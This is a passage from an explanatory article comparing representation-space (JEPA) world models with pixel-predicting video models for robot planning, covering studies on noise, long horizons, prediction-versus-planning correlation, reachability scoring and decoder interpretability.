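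CompACT can still produce a picture by using a second network to generate missing texture and shadow that fit the tokens. The search then compares that picture with the goal. This took 3.87 seconds, longer than the rollouts. Comparing the tokens directly cut the total time to 2.15 seconds and raised the RECON error only from 1.330 to 1.379.

The supplement includes a proof that a representation doesn't need to carry more information than the choice of the best action, so four bits would be enough for a robot with 16 possible moves. But the encoder in the proof outputs the best action itself, so it has already solved the planning problem. A general world model has to serve goals that nobody has chosen yet, and the proof doesn't establish how many bits that takes.

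### Noise and long plans

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, tested LeCun's argument in a controlled setting. Their world contains one point on a flat surface, and each action accelerates it. The model receives the point's position and speed mixed into a longer list with distracting features and random noise unrelated to the action or the goal.

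The researchers trained two versions of the same network, one to predict the next observation, including its noise, and the other to predict that observation's representation. They used both to plan with the cross-entropy method, and varied how heavily the noise counted in the observation model's training and how many planning decisions the point needed to reach its goal.

On short, easy tasks, the two versions did about equally well. The version that predicted representations did better as the noise and the number of decisions increased. The gap was widest at 25 decisions, where the other version's success rate fell sharply.

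This supports the argument under favorable conditions. The noise was irrelevant by design, and the observations were lists of features rather than pictures. A test in which some of the unpredictable features mattered to the goal would be more demanding.

Cui and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a plan can lose to imperfect prediction. They define regret as the gap between the best plan's chance of reaching the goal and the chosen plan's chance. Leaving out some constants, for a plan of $T$ steps and a representation of $k$ numbers,

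$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; T\,\sqrt{\;\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; \text{sample error}\;}$$

The values $\sigma_i$ measure the strength of the patterns that link a state and an action to the next state, from strongest to weakest. If the first three are 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and the rest are zero, a representation of one number leaves out 0.26 and a representation of two leaves out only 0.01. But the sample error grows with the representation's size $k$, because a richer representation needs more training examples to learn. Predicting the full observation leaves nothing out but has the largest sample error.

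More training data reduces the sample error, so it should shrink the advantage of a small representation. For plans of more than one step, the formula's proof also assumes that every action has exactly one possible outcome. It therefore doesn't cover multi-step plans with uncertain outcomes, the case that matters most to LeCun's argument.

Long plans are also difficult for models that predict representations. In tests by Cui and colleagues, DINO-WM succeeded on Push-T 64.0% of the time at a planning horizon of 25 steps, 24.7% at 50 and 6.7% at 75. Combining signals from two depths of its image network raised success at 75 steps to 14.0%.

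### Better predictions, same plans

Developers usually choose between versions of a model by how well each predicts the next representation. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) warns that this can mislead, because a representation can predict observations well enough and still lack a distinction that matters for choosing an action. Researchers had already found a weak link between prediction and control in other kinds of world model. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) measured that link in LeWorldModel.

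Each model learns its own representation space, so prediction errors are hard to compare between models. Cheung and He trained a separate network to estimate physical quantities, such as a block's position and angle, from the representations of real frames. They then froze this network and applied it to the predicted representations to measure the prediction error in physical terms.

They continued training a released version of LeWorldModel for five more passes through the data, three times with different random seeds. They tested each saved version on 50 goals with the same three planning seeds. The table shows the averages for Push-T, and its last column covers goals whose starting position was rare in the training data.

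| Extra epochs | Prediction error, compared with the start | Goals reached | Goals reached from rare positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 68% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 63% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 62% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 61% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch improved both the predictions and the plans, but after that only the predictions kept improving. Across the 15 versions from epochs one to five, there was essentially no correlation between prediction error and success (−0.010). The last column shows that this wasn't because the task had become too easy to show any improvement.

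In Two-Room, continued training cut the prediction error by 93%, but success changed by −0.7 points (margin of error −4.2 to +3.1). On the cube task, the predictor was less accurate than assuming that everything keeps moving at the same speed, but it still reached most goals.

These results come from one small model and three simple worlds, and the range of errors after the first epoch was narrow. Cheung and He also measured only single-step predictions, while a planner chains several together. That difference may matter, because when Terver and colleagues compared training methods, the best plans came from models also trained on chains of predictions, two steps long for simulated navigation and six for real robot data.

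Cheung and He also retested unchanged models with different planning seeds, and the same model scored anywhere from 58% to 84% on the cube task. A slight difference, such as DINO-WM's lead over LeWorldModel on that task, could easily be due to chance. They nearly credited an extra training signal with cutting the Two-Room error by 92%, but five more epochs of ordinary training cut it by 93%.

### The nearest plan can be the wrong one

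Search needs a score for each plan, and distance to the goal is a poor score when the route is indirect. In Two-Room, a dot pressed against the wall scores well if its target is just on the other side, even though it would have to go back and around through the door to reach it.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWorldModel to predict several steps ahead and to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. The reachability labels come from the recordings. If a recording gets from A to B in 12 steps, B is labeled reachable within 15 steps and unreachable within 10. An unreachable label can be wrong, since there may be a shorter route that the recording didn't take.

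The planner can use the estimate to adjust each plan's distance score:

$$\text{score} = \text{distance} \times (1 - \lambda R)$$

$R$ runs from 0 to 1 and estimates whether the goal is within reach from some point along the plan. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A plan that heads for the door ends at a distance of 1.0 and has $R = 0.9$, so its score is 0.55. A plan that runs into the wall ends closer, at 0.7, but has $R = 0.1$, so its score is about 0.67. The planner selects the plan with the lower score, which is now the one that heads for the door.

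These changes raised the success rate from 52.8% to 83.6% on Wall, a task where distance is an especially bad guide. They also raised it on three of the four other tasks, compared with a version that had only trained for longer. The exception was Push-T, where success was already high.

Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found a simpler mistake. A planner often looks several steps ahead but carries out only the first few before planning again. If it scores plans by their final state, it uses a state the agent never reaches. Scoring the state where the agent stops to replan fixed the problem on Push-T and Two-Room.

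The correction wasn't enough in a version of Two-Room with a distant door, where moving towards the goal leads the wrong way. The agent reached the goal 26.5% of the time with the best distance-based score, and between 78.8% and 92.7% of the time when given intermediate targets, depending on the method.

V-JEPA 2-AC relied on the same kind of help. To pick up and place an object, it received three goal pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. Given only the final picture, the robot would have to move away from the layout it shows before approaching it. Someone has to supply these pictures, and the researchers note that people would find it more natural to give a robot its goal in words.

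### What a person can't check

Google's researchers could see in video from their Veo simulator that a robot was about to hit someone's hand, but nobody could see that in a list of 192 numbers. After training LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues trained a decoder only to see what the model's representations contained. On the cube task, the decoder's pictures showed the right scene but lost details such as the angle of the gripper.

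Measurements in the LeWorldModel paper agree with this. Small networks trained to read physical quantities from the model's representations recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998 with the truth, but the correlation for its rotation was only 0.21. DINO-WM, which has a much larger encoder, reached 0.92 for rotation. A planner that used LeWorldModel to turn a key would have little information about the gripper's rotation, and the decoded picture would be the only visible sign of the problem.

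The representation also captures less about appearance than about position. When Maes and colleagues made an object jump to a random place in a recording, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply in all three worlds they tested. When an object changed colour, the rise was not statistically significant. Low sensitivity to colour is probably useful for a robot pushing blocks, but it could be harmful on a phone where the only sign of a failed payment is a green tick that turns red.

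### Why robotics still predicts pixels

Before working on the Veo simulator, Majumdar found LeCun's argument convincing, but now sees strong reasons to keep predicting pixels for the next few years.

Predicting pixels gives a model a clear training task. Like the next word for a chatbot, the next frame is a fixed target, so it can't collapse, and it has hundreds of thousands of values. A JEPA has to learn what to predict as well as how to predict it, and Majumdar considers it an open question whether the features that are easy to predict are also the ones a robot needs. The best evidence that they can be is DINO, a family of image networks trained in a similar way, whose features work well for many visual tasks.

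Majumdar also argues that developers can measure progress on video with standard scores such as LPIPS and FID, while a JEPA's training loss may not track its usefulness. Cheung and He's results support the claim about training loss. The claim about video scores is weaker, because picture scores can also be misleading, as the DreamTrue tests showed.

Video also works with existing tools. A vision-language model can check several generated futures and discard the implausible ones. Image editors and camera-based policies work with video models too, as in the Veo tests. Majumdar considers the biggest advantage commercial, because film and social media companies will pay for better video generators whether or not robots ever use them.

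Majumdar acknowledges that objects in robot videos duplicate, vanish or change shape, and that in early 2026 the quality rarely lasted beyond 20 to 30 seconds. Predicting every pixel over minutes or hours seems to Majumdar extremely hard and unnecessary. Majumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for two to three years, and JEPAs to be a critical part of robot world models within about five years. Majumdar also expects the two to work together, for example with a representation-space model helping a video model improve its output as it generates.

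One reader replied to the essay that neither approach may be enough, because video doesn't show forces or hidden objects, and that explicit models of geometry and motion could help. Representation-space models that learn from camera frames have the same limitation, although V-JEPA 2-AC also receives the position of the arm and gripper.
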